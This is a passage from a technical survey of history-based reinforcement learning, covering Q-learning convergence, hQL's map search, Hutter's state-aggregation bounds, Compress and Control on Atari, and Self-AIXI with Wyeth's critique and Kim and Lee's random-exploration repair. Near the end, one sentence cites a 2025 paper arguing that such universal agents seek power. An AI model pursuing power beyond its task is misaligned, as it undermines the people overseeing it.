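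The reward plus the discounted value of the best next action is a new estimate of the value of action a. The bracket contains the difference between this estimate and the old entry, called the temporal difference, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that difference added to the entry. If the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best next entry is 3, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 3.7 and the entry rises to 2.17. Like most formulas in this literature, the update leaves out the scaling factor 1 − γ, so with rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

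In a finite Markov decision process, the table converges to the optimal values Q* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink suitably. The rates for each entry must sum to infinity, so that learning doesn't stop too early, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. Q-learning is off-policy because the update uses the best next action even if the agent takes a different one. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the details of the exploration strategy therefore don't affect convergence.

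Q-learning doesn't predict observations, but it needs states that recur. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) defines such states with a map φ that assigns a state φ(h) to each history h. Hutter considers a map good if it keeps enough of the history for the agent to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. The states then form a Markov decision process, and the agent can use standard methods for solving it.

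Hutter compared maps by how many bits it takes to describe the agent's past states and rewards under each. The state sequence takes many bits to describe when there are too many states, and the rewards do when there are too few, because they then look random. Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter first tested this approach in *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011). Their agent searched for a single context tree to use as its map and ran Q-learning on the resulting states. It was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW, which averages over all such trees, and needed less time and memory.

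### Choosing the map by its value estimates

The 2011 agent learned its values without a model but still chose its map by how well the map predicted states. With the context trees used in practice, the sequence of states reveals the sequence of observations, so predicting the states means predicting everything the agent sees. If a game's screen shows a clock that is irrelevant to the reward, the agent may add states just to track the clock.

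Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, replaced this criterion with one based on value. Their algorithm, hQL, gives each map the cost

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\varphi)=\min_{Q}\;\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Bigl[r_{t+1}+\gamma\max_{a}Q(\varphi(h_{t+1}),a)-Q(\varphi(h_t),a_t)\Bigr]^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,|S|\,|A|\log_2 n$$

The sum is taken over the squared temporal differences in the whole history, using the best table Q for that map. It is small if the value of each state and action agrees with the reward and the value one step later. The last term penalizes the size of the table, which has |S| states and |A| actions, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Observations matter only if they help to predict value, so a map that tracks a clock with no effect on reward gets a larger penalty and no benefit.

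The Tiger problem shows how the penalty works. The agent has three actions and receives three possible observations, and Daswani and colleagues set β to 1.5. Using one more past observation to split a state into three adds six table entries, which raises the penalty by about 60 after 10,000 steps. The split lowers the total cost only if it reduces the first part by more than that. The errors from a missing distinction grow in proportion to the history length n, while the penalty grows only with log n, so a useful split eventually lowers the total cost.

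hQL looks for a good map by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate in order to escape from dead ends. The agent starts with 200 random actions and an initial map. It then repeats three steps:

1. It proposes small changes to the map, such as splitting one state or merging several. For each candidate it relabels the entire history, runs Q-learning on it and computes the cost. It accepts any improvement, and accepts a cost increase of Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls over time.
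2. It runs Q-learning on the history with the chosen map.
3. It acts on the resulting values for 100 steps, with some random exploration, and adds the new experience to the history.

Relabelling works because Q-learning is off-policy. The old data come from many different policies, which the agent based on maps it has since discarded.

Daswani and colleagues ran hQL 30 times on each of two small problems. In Tiger, it performed about as well as the 2011 agent. It found a map with seven states that keeps up to two past observations, which is enough for the agent to listen until two results in a row agree. In the cheese maze, hQL learned fastest, while the 2011 agent played well only near the end of the test. The reward sometimes fell suddenly when the agent switched maps, because it hadn't yet learned how to act well in the new states.

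### hQL against MC-AIXI on Pac-Man

For Pac-Man, Daswani and colleagues replaced the table with a weighted sum of features. Each feature indicates whether a particular bit of a recent observation was 0 or 1, and the search adds or removes features one at a time. The 2011 agent could not handle Pac-Man because the game's large observation space allowed too many possible trees.

| Agent | Processor cores | Memory | Time | Steps completed |
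|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI, 96 bits of history | 8 | 32 GB | 60 hours | 100,000 |
| MC-AIXI, 48 bits of history | 8 | 14.5 GB | 49.5 hours | 350,000 |
| hQL with linear features | 1 | 0.4 GB | 17.5 hours | 350,000 |

Daswani and colleagues describe the scores of hQL and the 48-bit MC-AIXI as comparable. They plot the scores as a moving average over 100,000 steps and give no final figures. hQL used one thirty-sixth as much memory as MC-AIXI and took about a third as long. If all eight of MC-AIXI's cores were busy throughout, MC-AIXI used more than 20 times as much processor time as hQL.

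The comparison rests on a single run, and its MC-AIXI agent was weaker than the one Veness and colleagues had tested. The full version, with a 96-bit history and a search four steps ahead, ran out of memory after 100,000 steps, so Daswani and colleagues cut the history to 48 bits, about two percepts, and the search to two steps. hQL could look back four observations. They argue that a short history may even help in Pac-Man, where an agent needs only the last one or two observations to avoid walls and ghosts and eat nearby food. The result is good evidence that predicting value takes far less memory than predicting percepts, but weaker evidence that hQL plays as well as a planner with a good model.

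There is also no proof that hQL finds the right map. If the frequencies of states, actions and rewards converged, minimising the cost function would eventually select the maps with the lowest error in any finite collection. But the agent's policy changes whenever its map does, and Daswani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this convergence. Q-learning with linear features can also diverge, although it didn't in their experiments.

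### How many states are enough

The original framework required states that form a Markov decision process. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proved that a much weaker condition is enough, namely that histories in the same state have nearly the same optimal values.

Suppose that whenever a map puts two histories in the same state, their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. For each state and action, take the average of what happens next over all histories in that state. Any weights will do. These averages define a small Markov decision process, even if the real sequence of states is nothing like one. Hutter showed that the best policy for the small process, applied to the original environment, loses at most

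$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the optimum after any history. The proof compares the two sets of values. Let δ be the largest difference between them. One step ahead, the difference is again at most δ, and discounting reduces it to γδ. Averaging over histories in the same state adds at most ε. Therefore δ ≤ γδ + ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/(1−γ). An agent that relies on the slightly wrong values loses at most twice that amount with each choice, and the discounted sum of these losses brings in the second factor of 1/(1−γ).

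States can be sufficient for computing values without being sufficient for predicting what comes next, as an example with four situations, A, B, C and D, shows. A leads to B or C with equal probability, and C always leads to B. B leads to A or D with equal probability, and D always leads to A. If A is merged with C, and B with D, the merged states are not Markov, because the chance of staying in the same merged state is one half from A but zero from C. But with γ = 0.9 and rewards of about 0.24 in A, 0.76 in B, 0 in C and 1 in D, both A and C have a value of 4.74, and both B and D have a value of 5.26. An agent that only needs values can therefore treat A and C as the same, although an agent that predicts what comes next has to distinguish them.

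This leads to a bound on the number of states. Round the Q* value of every action to a grid, and put two histories in the same state if all their rounded values agree. For a final loss of at most ε′, the number of states satisfies

$$|S|\;\le\;\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'\,(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}$$

The bound holds for every environment, however many observations or hidden states it has. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and a permitted loss of a tenth of the maximum value (ε′ = 10), it is about 8 × 10^21. That is far less than the roughly 10^60 underlying states of Pac-Man, but still much too large for a table.

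The number of actions appears in the exponent because the grid needs one dimension per action. Grouping histories by only their optimal value and best action would make the bound proportional to the number of actions. Hutter proved that this coarser grouping preserves the best policy if the values in each group are exactly equal, but left open the case where they are only approximately equal.

An agent that merges two situations with the same best action can still choose the wrong action. In Hutter's counterexample, one action gives a reward of 1/6 in a bad situation and 1 in a good one, and always leads to the bad situation. Another action gives 0 in the bad situation and 1/2 in the good one, and leads to each situation half the time. For an agent that maximizes only the next reward, the first action is better in both situations. If the agent merges them, however, always taking the first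 action yields an average of 1/6 per step, while always taking the second yields 1/4, so the agent chooses the second, worse action.

### Q-learning without Markov states

Hutter suggested in 2014 that Q-learning should also work on such states. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, proved it for the case in which the values agree exactly. Their condition, called state-uniformity, is

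$$\varphi(h)=\varphi(h')\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;Q^*(h,a)=Q^*(h',a)\quad\text{for every action }a$$

The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded, that learning rates are suitable, and that the agent can keep reaching every state whatever policy it follows. Under these assumptions, the table converges to Q* with probability one. State-uniformity is also necessary, because the table has only one entry for each state-action pair and cannot store two different values there.

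In the usual proof for Markov decision processes, every update has the same average effect, pulling the table towards Q* and shrinking the largest error by at least the factor γ. Without the Markov property, the average effect depends on the entire history and may change from step to step. Majeed and Hutter's main observation is that under state-uniformity all these different updates still pull towards the same table and shrink the error by the same factor, so their order doesn't matter.

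In tests, Q-learning found the right values both in the example with the four situations and in a problem with infinitely many hidden states. In the second problem, the agent must enter the right key in each of three states, and the probability that the environment accepts the key equals the share of keys accepted so far, with a minimum of 1 per cent. The dynamics need not settle, but the rewards change with them so that the optimal values stay fixed. The rewards in both problems were designed to cancel the differences in dynamics exactly, and few natural problems would have such rewards.

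Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning can fail badly outside Markov problems. In 1994, Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan published examples in which the best fixed choice of action for each observation does arbitrarily worse than the best policy overall. Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), explains that these examples violate state-uniformity. Convergence alone can hold more widely, and *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) gives conditions under which Q-learning converges to some limit in a non-Markov environment. It also cites an earlier result that, when states consist of a fixed number of recent observations, the limit is near-optimal if the agent's initial beliefs about the hidden state lose their influence quickly enough.

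### Finding the map while acting

The convergence theorem does not fully cover the setting of Hutter's bound. The rounding that keeps the number of states finite puts histories with slightly different values in the same state, but Majeed and Hutter's proof requires the values to be equal. They left the approximate case open and noted that it is a form of function approximation, with which Q-learning is known to diverge in some cases.

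A larger problem is finding the map. Hutter's construction sorts histories by their Q* values, and an agent that knew those values could act optimally without any map. He therefore presents the theorem as a reason to search a rich collection of maps for one that represents Q* well, even if its states are not Markov. Majeed and Hutter assume that the agent already has a suitable map and do not address how to learn it.

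An agent can't judge a map just by solving the small problem the map creates, because even a map that puts all histories in a single state has values that satisfy the Bellman equations for that state exactly. Hutter proposes comparing each map with finer ones. If splitting the states further changes neither the values nor the best actions, the coarser map is good enough. He worked this out only for unlimited data and a collection of maps that includes an exact one.

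With limited data, the agent's behaviour also affects which maps look good. Suppose the agent plays a version of Tiger that never ends, using a map that keeps only the latest listening result. Opening a door then loses 6.5 on average, so the agent does better to keep listening, which loses 1 per step. Once it stops exploring at random, it never opens a door after two matching results, so its history gains no further evidence that a map keeping two results would be better.

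Some algorithms with performance guarantees do choose a map while acting. Odalric-Ambrym Maillard, Rémi Munos and Daniil Ryabko developed the first of one such family in 2011. Over T steps, the total loss of these algorithms compared with the best policy grows roughly as T raised to a power between 1/2 and 2/3, so the loss per step goes to zero. But they need at least one map in the collection to produce a true Markov decision process. Hutter thought that much of their analysis would carry over to his weaker condition, though their analysis concerns average reward and his theorems concern discounted reward. As of 2014, no algorithm with a performance guarantee could learn a map under the weaker condition.

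Kim and Lee wrote in 2026 that a gap remains, because Hutter's theorem shows that a good map exists but not how to learn one, and the results they cite on learning maps don't cover choosing actions. AIQI doesn't need such a map because it predicts returns from the full history.

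## Compress and Control, which turns a compressor into a value estimate

Feature reinforcement learning depends on a good map from histories to states, which is hard to find. *Compress and Control* (Veness, Bellemare et al., 2014) describes a method that needs no such map and can use raw observations, such as the pixels of a game screen. Joel Veness and Marcus Hutter, who had both worked on MC-AIXI-CTW, helped develop it. The method estimates the value of an action from how well a compressor shortens the current observation, without simulating the future.

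The idea comes from a text classification method that Frank, Chui and Witten introduced in 2000. To decide whether an article is about sport or politics, one can add it separately to a file of known sport articles and a file of known politics articles, and see which compressed file grows less. This works because every compressor implies a probability model. If adding an item takes ℓ more bits, the compressor in effect gives that item probability 2^−ℓ. Compress and Control sorts game screens in the same way, but by the return that followed them.

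### From returns to Q-values

The method evaluates a fixed policy in a Markov decision process. The return z is the plain sum of the next m rewards, without discounting. The Q-value is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{z}z\,P(z\mid s,a)$$

Bayes' rule expresses these probabilities through two others:

$$P(z\mid s,a)=\frac{P(s\mid z,a)\,P(z\mid a)}{\sum_{z'}P(s\mid z',a)\,P(z'\mid a)}$$

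P(z | a) is how often the return z follows action a. P(s | z, a) is how often the agent was in state s on the occasions when it took action a and the return z followed. The agent learns both from its own experience:

1. After each action it waits until m rewards have arrived, adds them up, and attaches the total z to the state s and action a from which it started.
2. It adds s to the data of a density model reserved for that pair of z and a. A density model is any rule that assigns probabilities to states, including a compressor.
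3. It adds z to the data of a second model, which estimates the frequency of each return after action a.
4. To value an action in the current state, it computes the probability of that state under each of the action's density models, applies Bayes' rule, and averages the returns.

Suppose the return is always 0 or 1 and the agent can move left or right. So far, 30 per cent of left moves and 50 per cent of right moves have led to a return of 1. For left moves, adding the current screen to the states that preceded a return of 1 takes 10 bits, and adding it to those that preceded a return of 0 takes 12 bits. The estimate for moving left is then

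$$\frac{0.3\times2^{-10}}{0.3\times2^{-10}+0.7\times2^{-12}}=\frac{1.2}{1.9}\approx0.63$$

For right moves, both files grow by 11 bits, so the screen provides no evidence and the estimate stays at 0.5. The agent should move left, even though left moves have the worse record overall.

Only the difference between the two lengths matters. If both models use 100 extra bits to encode a complicated background, those bits cancel out. But if one model needs 10 more bits than the other to encode a detail that has nothing to do with reward, the odds still shift by a factor of about a thousand. A full screen can take thousands of bits to encode, so the models have to be accurate about the features that distinguish good situations from bad ones.

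It may seem roundabout to model states given returns when the agent wants returns given states. Catt argues that there are usually far more states than actions or returns, which makes the reversed probabilities easier to learn. Veness and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that modelling the inputs can be much harder than classifying them directly, and that the main attraction is being able to use existing compressors on complicated data. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) uses Bayes' rule in a way that avoids this difficulty. It holds the state fixed and models the action instead:

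$$P(z\mid s,a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid s,z)\,P(z\mid s)$$

This requires no density model of states, and it performed better in practice than modelling the state and action together.

### When the estimates converge

The formula makes sense only if P(z | s, a) does not change over time. Veness and colleagues prove that it doesn't by looking at windows of m + 1 consecutive steps, each containing a state, the action taken there and the rewards that make up the return. Under a fixed policy, the sequence of windows is itself a Markov chain. If the original chain keeps revisiting all its states, the chain of windows has a stationary distribution, in which every window has a fixed long-run frequency. The probabilities in Bayes' rule come from this distribution.

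Their consistency theorem has four conditions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the horizon m is finite.
- The policy stays fixed.
- The resulting chain can get from any state to any other, takes a finite time on average to come back, and isn't locked into a regular cycle.
- The density models are consistent, meaning that their estimates converge to the true frequencies.

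Then for every state s, action a and tolerance ε > 0, the estimate after n steps satisfies

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P\bigl[\,|\hat Q^{\pi}_n(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)|\ge\varepsilon\,\bigr]=0$$

If the errors of the density models shrink at the rate n^(−1/2), so does the error of the Q-value. More precisely, there is a constant c such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

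Four times as much experience therefore halves the bound. Simple counting achieves this rate, and so does a form of context tree weighting that predicts a state one component at a time. The theorem doesn't give c. Catt expects such constants to depend on how quickly the effect of the chain's starting state fades, and leaves calculating them to future research.

With simple counting, the method reduces to something familiar. Write n(s,z,a) for the number of times the agent took action a in state s and then received the return z, and leave out a symbol to sum over it. The product in the numerator of Bayes' rule becomes

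$$\frac{n(s,z,a)}{n(z,a)}\times\frac{n(z,a)}{n(a)}=\frac{n(s,z,a)}{n(a)}$$

and dividing by the sum over all returns leaves n(s,z,a)/n(s,a). The estimated Q-value is then just the average return that followed action a in state s, which is the ordinary Monte Carlo estimate. The detour through Bayes' rule can help only if the density model generalises, so that a screen the agent has never seen gets a higher probability when it resembles earlier ones.

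Veness and colleagues first tested the method on a simplified version of Blackjack, using a fixed policy that stops at 20 or 21 and otherwise takes another card. Each of the game's 200 states combines the dealer's card, the player's total and whether the player holds a usable ace. With two actions and three possible returns (−1, 0 and 1), the method needs six models of states and two of returns. All eight are counting models that start with half a count for every outcome. Over 100,000 episodes, averaged across 10,000 trials, the errors closely followed those of a Monte Carlo estimate and fell towards zero. They were slightly smaller early on because the initial half counts smooth out the first few results. The test confirms the theorem but shows no advantage over simply averaging returns.

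### Playing Atari with a file compressor

The Atari experiments used the method to choose actions. A screen has 160 × 210 pixels with 128 possible colours each, which gives far too many states to list in a table. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up or down or keeps it still, and gets 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each it loses. An episode ends when one side reaches 21 points, so scores range from −21 to 21. The agent looked 80 steps ahead, or about five seconds of play. It took the action with the highest estimated value, except for a share of random actions that fell from 100 to 2 per cent over the first 200,000 steps.

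Veness and colleagues compared three models of the screen, each too simple to capture the game's dynamics fully. Each agent played ten trials of two million steps. The table gives the average score over the last 50 episodes, with the standard error in brackets.

| Model of the screen | How it assigns probabilities | Pong score |
|---|---|---|
| Factored SAD | Counts the image patches that have appeared in each region of the screen | 3.29 (2.49) |
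| Lempel-Ziv | Searches earlier screens for the longest matching run of pixels | −0.09 (1.79) |
| Logistic regression | Predicts each pixel from its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere | −17.87 (0.38) |

The first two agents won about half their games, and the standard errors are too large to say which was better. The Lempel-Ziv result is more surprising because the algorithm, which belongs to the family used in Zip files, contains nothing specific to video games, yet the agent played about as well as the game's built-in opponent. Logistic regression did much worse, though Veness and colleagues suspected that longer training would have helped. All three agents ran in real time or faster.

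A fourth agent used SkipCTS, a relative of context tree weighting that Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie had adapted to Atari screens. The agent learned a near-optimal policy in Pong and reached competitive scores in Freeway and Q*bert. Veness and colleagues also used SkipCTS in the conventional way, as a forward model for Monte Carlo tree search. The best of these planning agents never scored above −14 in Pong and did no better than random play in the other two games, although it used orders of magnitude more computation.

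This is the most informative of the experiments because the same kind of density model worked in Compress and Control but failed as a forward model for tree search. Errors build up over the future screens that tree search generates, whereas Compress and Control only has to assess the current, real screen. Veness and colleagues concluded that their approach seems to tolerate inaccurate models better, but thought it too early to generalise. The experiment covered only three games and one type of model, so another search method or a better forward model might have matched Compress and Control.

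The consistency theorem does not cover the Atari runs, because the policy changes whenever the estimates do. During the first 200,000 steps, a tenth of each trial, play was on average about half random. The returns from those steps stay in the models and make good positions look worse than they are for a skilled player, much as careless second presses distorted the table of returns in the button example. Veness and colleagues suggested density models that adapt to changing data, and wrote that extending the theorem to changing policies was highly desirable. In 2022, Catt still listed policies that change over time as future work.

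The experiments influenced later research. Catt credits Compress and Control as the first method to learn a distribution over returns, an approach now called distributional reinforcement learning. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos popularised this approach with neural networks in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and wrote that their results echoed the very fast learning seen in the earlier work.

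### Too many returns, too many actions

The method keeps a separate model of states for every combination of return and action. In Pong, 80 rewards of −1, 0 or 1 allow at most 161 different returns, so three actions require at most 483 models, and far fewer in practice because few points are scored in five seconds. With discounting, each reward counts slightly less than the last, so even if every reward is 0 or 1, 80 steps can produce up to 2^80 different returns, or about 10^24. Veness and colleagues proposed dividing the range of returns into intervals by repeated halving. Ten halvings give 1,024 intervals. AIQI, which predicts returns in general environments, also rounds them to a grid.

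The agent also learns only from completed returns. Veness and colleagues left open whether it could bootstrap, that is, learn from its existing estimates for later states, as Q-learning does.

Time and memory grow in proportion to the number of actions, so large sets of actions are a problem too. Catt wanted to use the method to turn a language model into an agent that pursues goals, where an action might be any sentence. His solution, Compress and Converse, has the agent choose one bit at a time. An arithmetic decoder, the part of a compressor that turns bits back into text, uses the language model's probabilities to convert the bits into a sentence. The agent then has only two actions, 0 and 1, and the state includes the bits chosen so far.

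Catt proved that the estimates still converge to the true values, provided that the original chain meets the theorem's conditions and that some pair of actions has codes whose lengths differ by exactly one bit. If every code had an even length, for example, the chain would be locked into a cycle of period two. Training the language model on additional text beforehand doesn't affect convergence. Catt reports no experiments with this version, so it is unclear how well it would work with real language models.

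### Is it model-free?

Veness and colleagues describe Compress and Control as model-based because it estimates values by learning a probabilistic model of states. They distinguish it from simulation-based methods such as MC-AIXI-CTW. They count a model of states as a model of the environment even if it can't generate possible futures.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) compares several agents in a table and lists Compress and Control as having no environment model and doing no planning. Veness and Hutter co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is probably about terminology rather than how the method works. The later paper classifies agents by whether they learn an explicit model of their environment, and it describes Compress and Control as using sequence predictors to estimate the distribution of returns directly. The table also lists the method as Bayes-optimal,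 which is harder to justify because the 2014 theorem concerns the value of a fixed policy, and the 2014 paper left any formal connection to AIXI for future work.

Kim and Lee write that Compress and Control, unlike AIQI, takes a model-based approach to evaluating its policy. They define model-based agents as those that explicitly infer and use a model of the environment. They don't explain how Compress and Control fits this definition, but presumably they mean its density models of states, since AIQI's predictor assigns probabilities only to returns.

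These density models can leave out basic information that a planner would need, such as which state comes next. Suppose two environments each have three states, A, B and C, and one action. At each step the agent stays where it is with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves on, in the order A, B, C, A in the first environment and in the reverse order in the second. Acting in A brings a reward of 1, and acting in B or C brings 0. If the horizon is one step, Compress and Control learns the same probabilities in both environments, because a return of 1 always comes from A and a return of 0 comes equally often from B and C. The agent therefore can't use these models to work out whether B or C comes after A.

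Compress and Control is closer to model-free methods because it never predicts the percept that will follow an action. But it still has to model everything on the screen, including details that don't affect reward, whereas hQL can ignore a clock that doesn't help predict value.

Whether Compress and Control counts as model-free matters less for Kim and Lee's claim that AIQI is the first model-free agent with an optimality proof in general environments, because the Compress and Control theorem covers only fully observable Markov decision processes. The theorem also shows only that the agent can evaluate a fixed policy, not that it will find a good one.

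## Self-AIXI, which replaces planning by predicting its own actions

Compress and Control estimates the value of an action from the returns that followed it in the past, and those returns depend on what the agent did next. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, models this dependence by learning to predict its own actions in the same way that AIXI learns to predict percepts. It values each action based on the actions it predicts it will take afterwards. It still has an environment model, but it doesn't search for the best plan.

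AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind, partly motivated Self-AIXI. Both search ahead before each move and train a neural network to predict the moves that the search selects, so the results of past searches improve later play. AIXI, by contrast, keeps nothing from its planning and plans from scratch after every percept. Catt and colleagues saw the DeepMind programs as predicting their own improvements, and wanted to know whether an agent built on that idea could be optimal.

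### Two mixtures and one maximum

Alongside the environment mixture ξ, Self-AIXI has a mixture ζ over policies that it might be following:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Here ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π after history h. Each time the agent acts, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the policies that assigned that action a high probability. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value under both mixtures:

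$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

This is the expected return if percepts follow ξ and all of the agent's later actions follow ζ. Written out up to step m, it resembles AIXI's formula with every maximum after the first replaced by an average:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{e_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{t+1}}\,\mathbb{E}_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\mathbb{E}_{a_m}\,\mathbb{E}_{e_m}\bigl[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\cdots+\gamma^{m-t}r_m\bigr]$$

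There are as many possible futures as before, but an average is much easier to estimate than AIXI's nested maximum, which requires finding the best action at every history in the tree. The agent can sample complete futures, drawing percepts from ξ and actions from ζ, and average their returns. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 samples per action bring the estimate within 0.05 of the true average with 95 per cent probability, however many futures there are.

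Self-AIXI still needs ξ to sample percepts, so Kim and Lee class it as model-based, as Catt and colleagues do themselves. If ξ covers all computable environments, Self-AIXI is as uncomputable as AIXI.

The repeated two-button game, with two presses and a fresh button B in each round, shows how the agent learns to rely on its own later choices. Suppose the agent counts only the current round's rewards, and ζ contains two policies. Both choose the first press at random, but one chooses the second press sensibly and the other chooses it at random. If the sensible policy has weight s, opening with A is worth 0.95 + 0.05s and opening with B is worth 0.85 + 0.25s, so B is better only if s is above one half.

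AIXI opens with B from the first round because its plan includes the best second press. Self-AIXI with s = 0.2 opens with A at first, but its second press is still sensible because it has no later behaviour to predict. The sensible policy gives that press probability 1 and the random policy gives it 1/2, so the odds in favour of the sensible policy double every round. They start at 1 to 4 and reach 2 to 1 after three rounds, so Self-AIXI opens with B from the fourth round on.

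### The convergence argument

The general proof that this happens starts from dominance, which means that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Self-AIXI's own policy, π_S, gives it. Dominance holds if the class of policies contains π_S. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins therefore applies to the self-model, as it does to the environment mixture. The total variation distance between the futures that ζ and π_S produce in ξ goes to zero in expectation, and so does the difference between their values.

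Next, compare three ways of acting after a history h. The agent could follow ζ throughout, take the best action once and then follow ζ, or take the best action at every step, as Self-AIXI does. Each is worth at least as much as the one before:

$$V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h)\;\le\;\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)\;\le\;V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h)$$

The first inequality holds because an average never exceeds a maximum. The second is the policy improvement theorem of reinforcement learning. As the gap between the outer values shrinks to zero, so does the gain from improving a single action, because the middle value lies between them.

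The published proof has an equals sign in place of the second inequality, but equality does not hold in general. For example, in the first round of the button game, with s = 0.2, the three values are 0.93, 0.96 and 1.00. The error does not affect the conclusion, because the argument uses only the inequality.

An agent that can't gain by changing a single action after any history satisfies the Bellman equations, so it is optimal. Self-AIXI's one-step gain vanishes only on average, however, and only over the histories it actually produces. Let Δ(h) be the amount by which the value of ζ falls short of AIXI's after history h, and let β be an upper bound on the expected one-step gain. Expanding the values by one step gives

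$$\mathbb{E}\,[\Delta(h)]\;\le\;\beta+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\Delta(hae)\Bigr]$$

The maximum runs over all actions, including those the agent never takes. To control it, Catt and colleagues assume that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". This means that the last expectation is at most 1 + α times the expected shortfall after the action the agent really takes, for some α with 1 + α < 1/γ. Under this assumption,

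$$\mathbb{E}\,[\Delta(h)]\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

and since β goes to zero, the shortfall does too. The assumption is strict for patient agents. With γ = 0.99, the shortfall after the worst action may exceed the shortfall after the agent's own action by only about 1 per cent on average. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments.

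The expectation above is over histories drawn from the mixture ξ. If they are drawn from a true environment μ instead, the expectation is at most 1/w(μ) times as large, where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ. Because this factor is fixed, it does not affect the limit. The main theorem, that Self-AIXI's expected value in the mixture converges to AIXI's, therefore holds in every environment of the class. To show that the two agents also achieve nearly the same value in the true environment, Catt and colleagues assume that ξ learns to predict what would happen if AIXI took over. This has to be assumed separately because ξ is updated only on the results of Self-AIXI's actions.

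The self-optimizing property for Self-AIXI needs another condition. Suppose Self-AIXI takes over the button game from a player who made the second press at random. The self-model has learned from that player's actions, and a single foolish press is enough to rule out the sensible policy. Self-AIXI then opens with A, although it knows the odds for B as well as AIXI does. AIXI has no self-model that the earlier play could distort, so it opens with B.

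The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that, after every history, ζ's value in the mixture is nearly as high as that of the policies known to become optimal. Catt and colleagues had not found any interesting classes of environments and policies that satisfy this and the theorem's other conditions.

### Sink or swim

Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, argued that the main theorem rests on unjustified assumptions. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), he points out that the original paper gives no example of a policy class that contains Self-AIXI. He also calls the off-policy condition inscrutable and writes that it "essentially assumes the conclusion".

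In his example, which he credits to a contributor called Diffractor, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims well, so the best policy is to jump in and swim. After jumping, however, it could also choose to sink. If the agent isn't sure what it would do in the water, it may stay on land and never find out that it would have swum. AIXI doesn't have this doubt because it plans the jump and the swim together.

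A small change to the button game produces the same failure. Suppose both policies in ζ open with A and then press A again. They differ only after opening with B, when one would choose sensibly and the other at random. Each has weight 0.5. Self-AIXI therefore values opening with A at 1.0 and opening with B at 0.975, so it opens with A. Because both policies predicted this, their weights stay the same and the agent presses A forever. Opening with B would have been worth 1.1, because the agent would have made the sensible second press.

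In this game ζ contains Self-AIXI's true policy and predicts every action correctly, so the convergence argument holds until it requires the off-policy condition. That condition fails because the shortfall is zero after A and 0.125 after B. Wyeth is therefore right to object that the condition rules out exactly the cases in which self-prediction can go wrong. The result in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* about agents that plan a few steps and then rely on self-prediction supports the same conclusion. The gap also affects later work. For example, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) takes the convergence as established when it argues that such agents seek power.

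Wyeth proposed a more transparent condition, which he calls self-trust: the agent starts out nearly certain that it will keep choosing the best action at every step. He offered a proof that this makes the agent nearly optimal, but has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails at a similar point, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

An agent can also benefit from being uncertain about its own actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it never predicts its own actions. An agent that does could learn that it loses control in those rooms and stay out.

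### Random exploration as a repair

Kim and Lee repair the proof by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − τ and otherwise picks an action at random. With |A| actions, each has probability at least τ/|A| at every step, so any sequence of k actions has probability at least (τ/|A|)^k. The self-model can therefore no longer stay wrong about a course of action just because the agent never tries it.

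In the changed button game with τ = 0.02, the agent opens with B about once in a hundred rounds. When it does, it almost always makes the sensible second press, which raises the odds of the sensible policy from 1:1 to almost 2:1. This makes B the better opening from then on, worth about 1.01 against 1.00 for A.

Kim and Lee prove that this agent is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, using the same chain of inequalities they use for AIQI. They don't need the off-policy condition or the assumption about what would happen if AIXI took over. The true environment must still be in the class ξ covers, and the agent's own policy must be in the class ζ covers. The tolerance ε depends on τ and can't reach zero for a fixed τ, because the agent never stops taking random actions.

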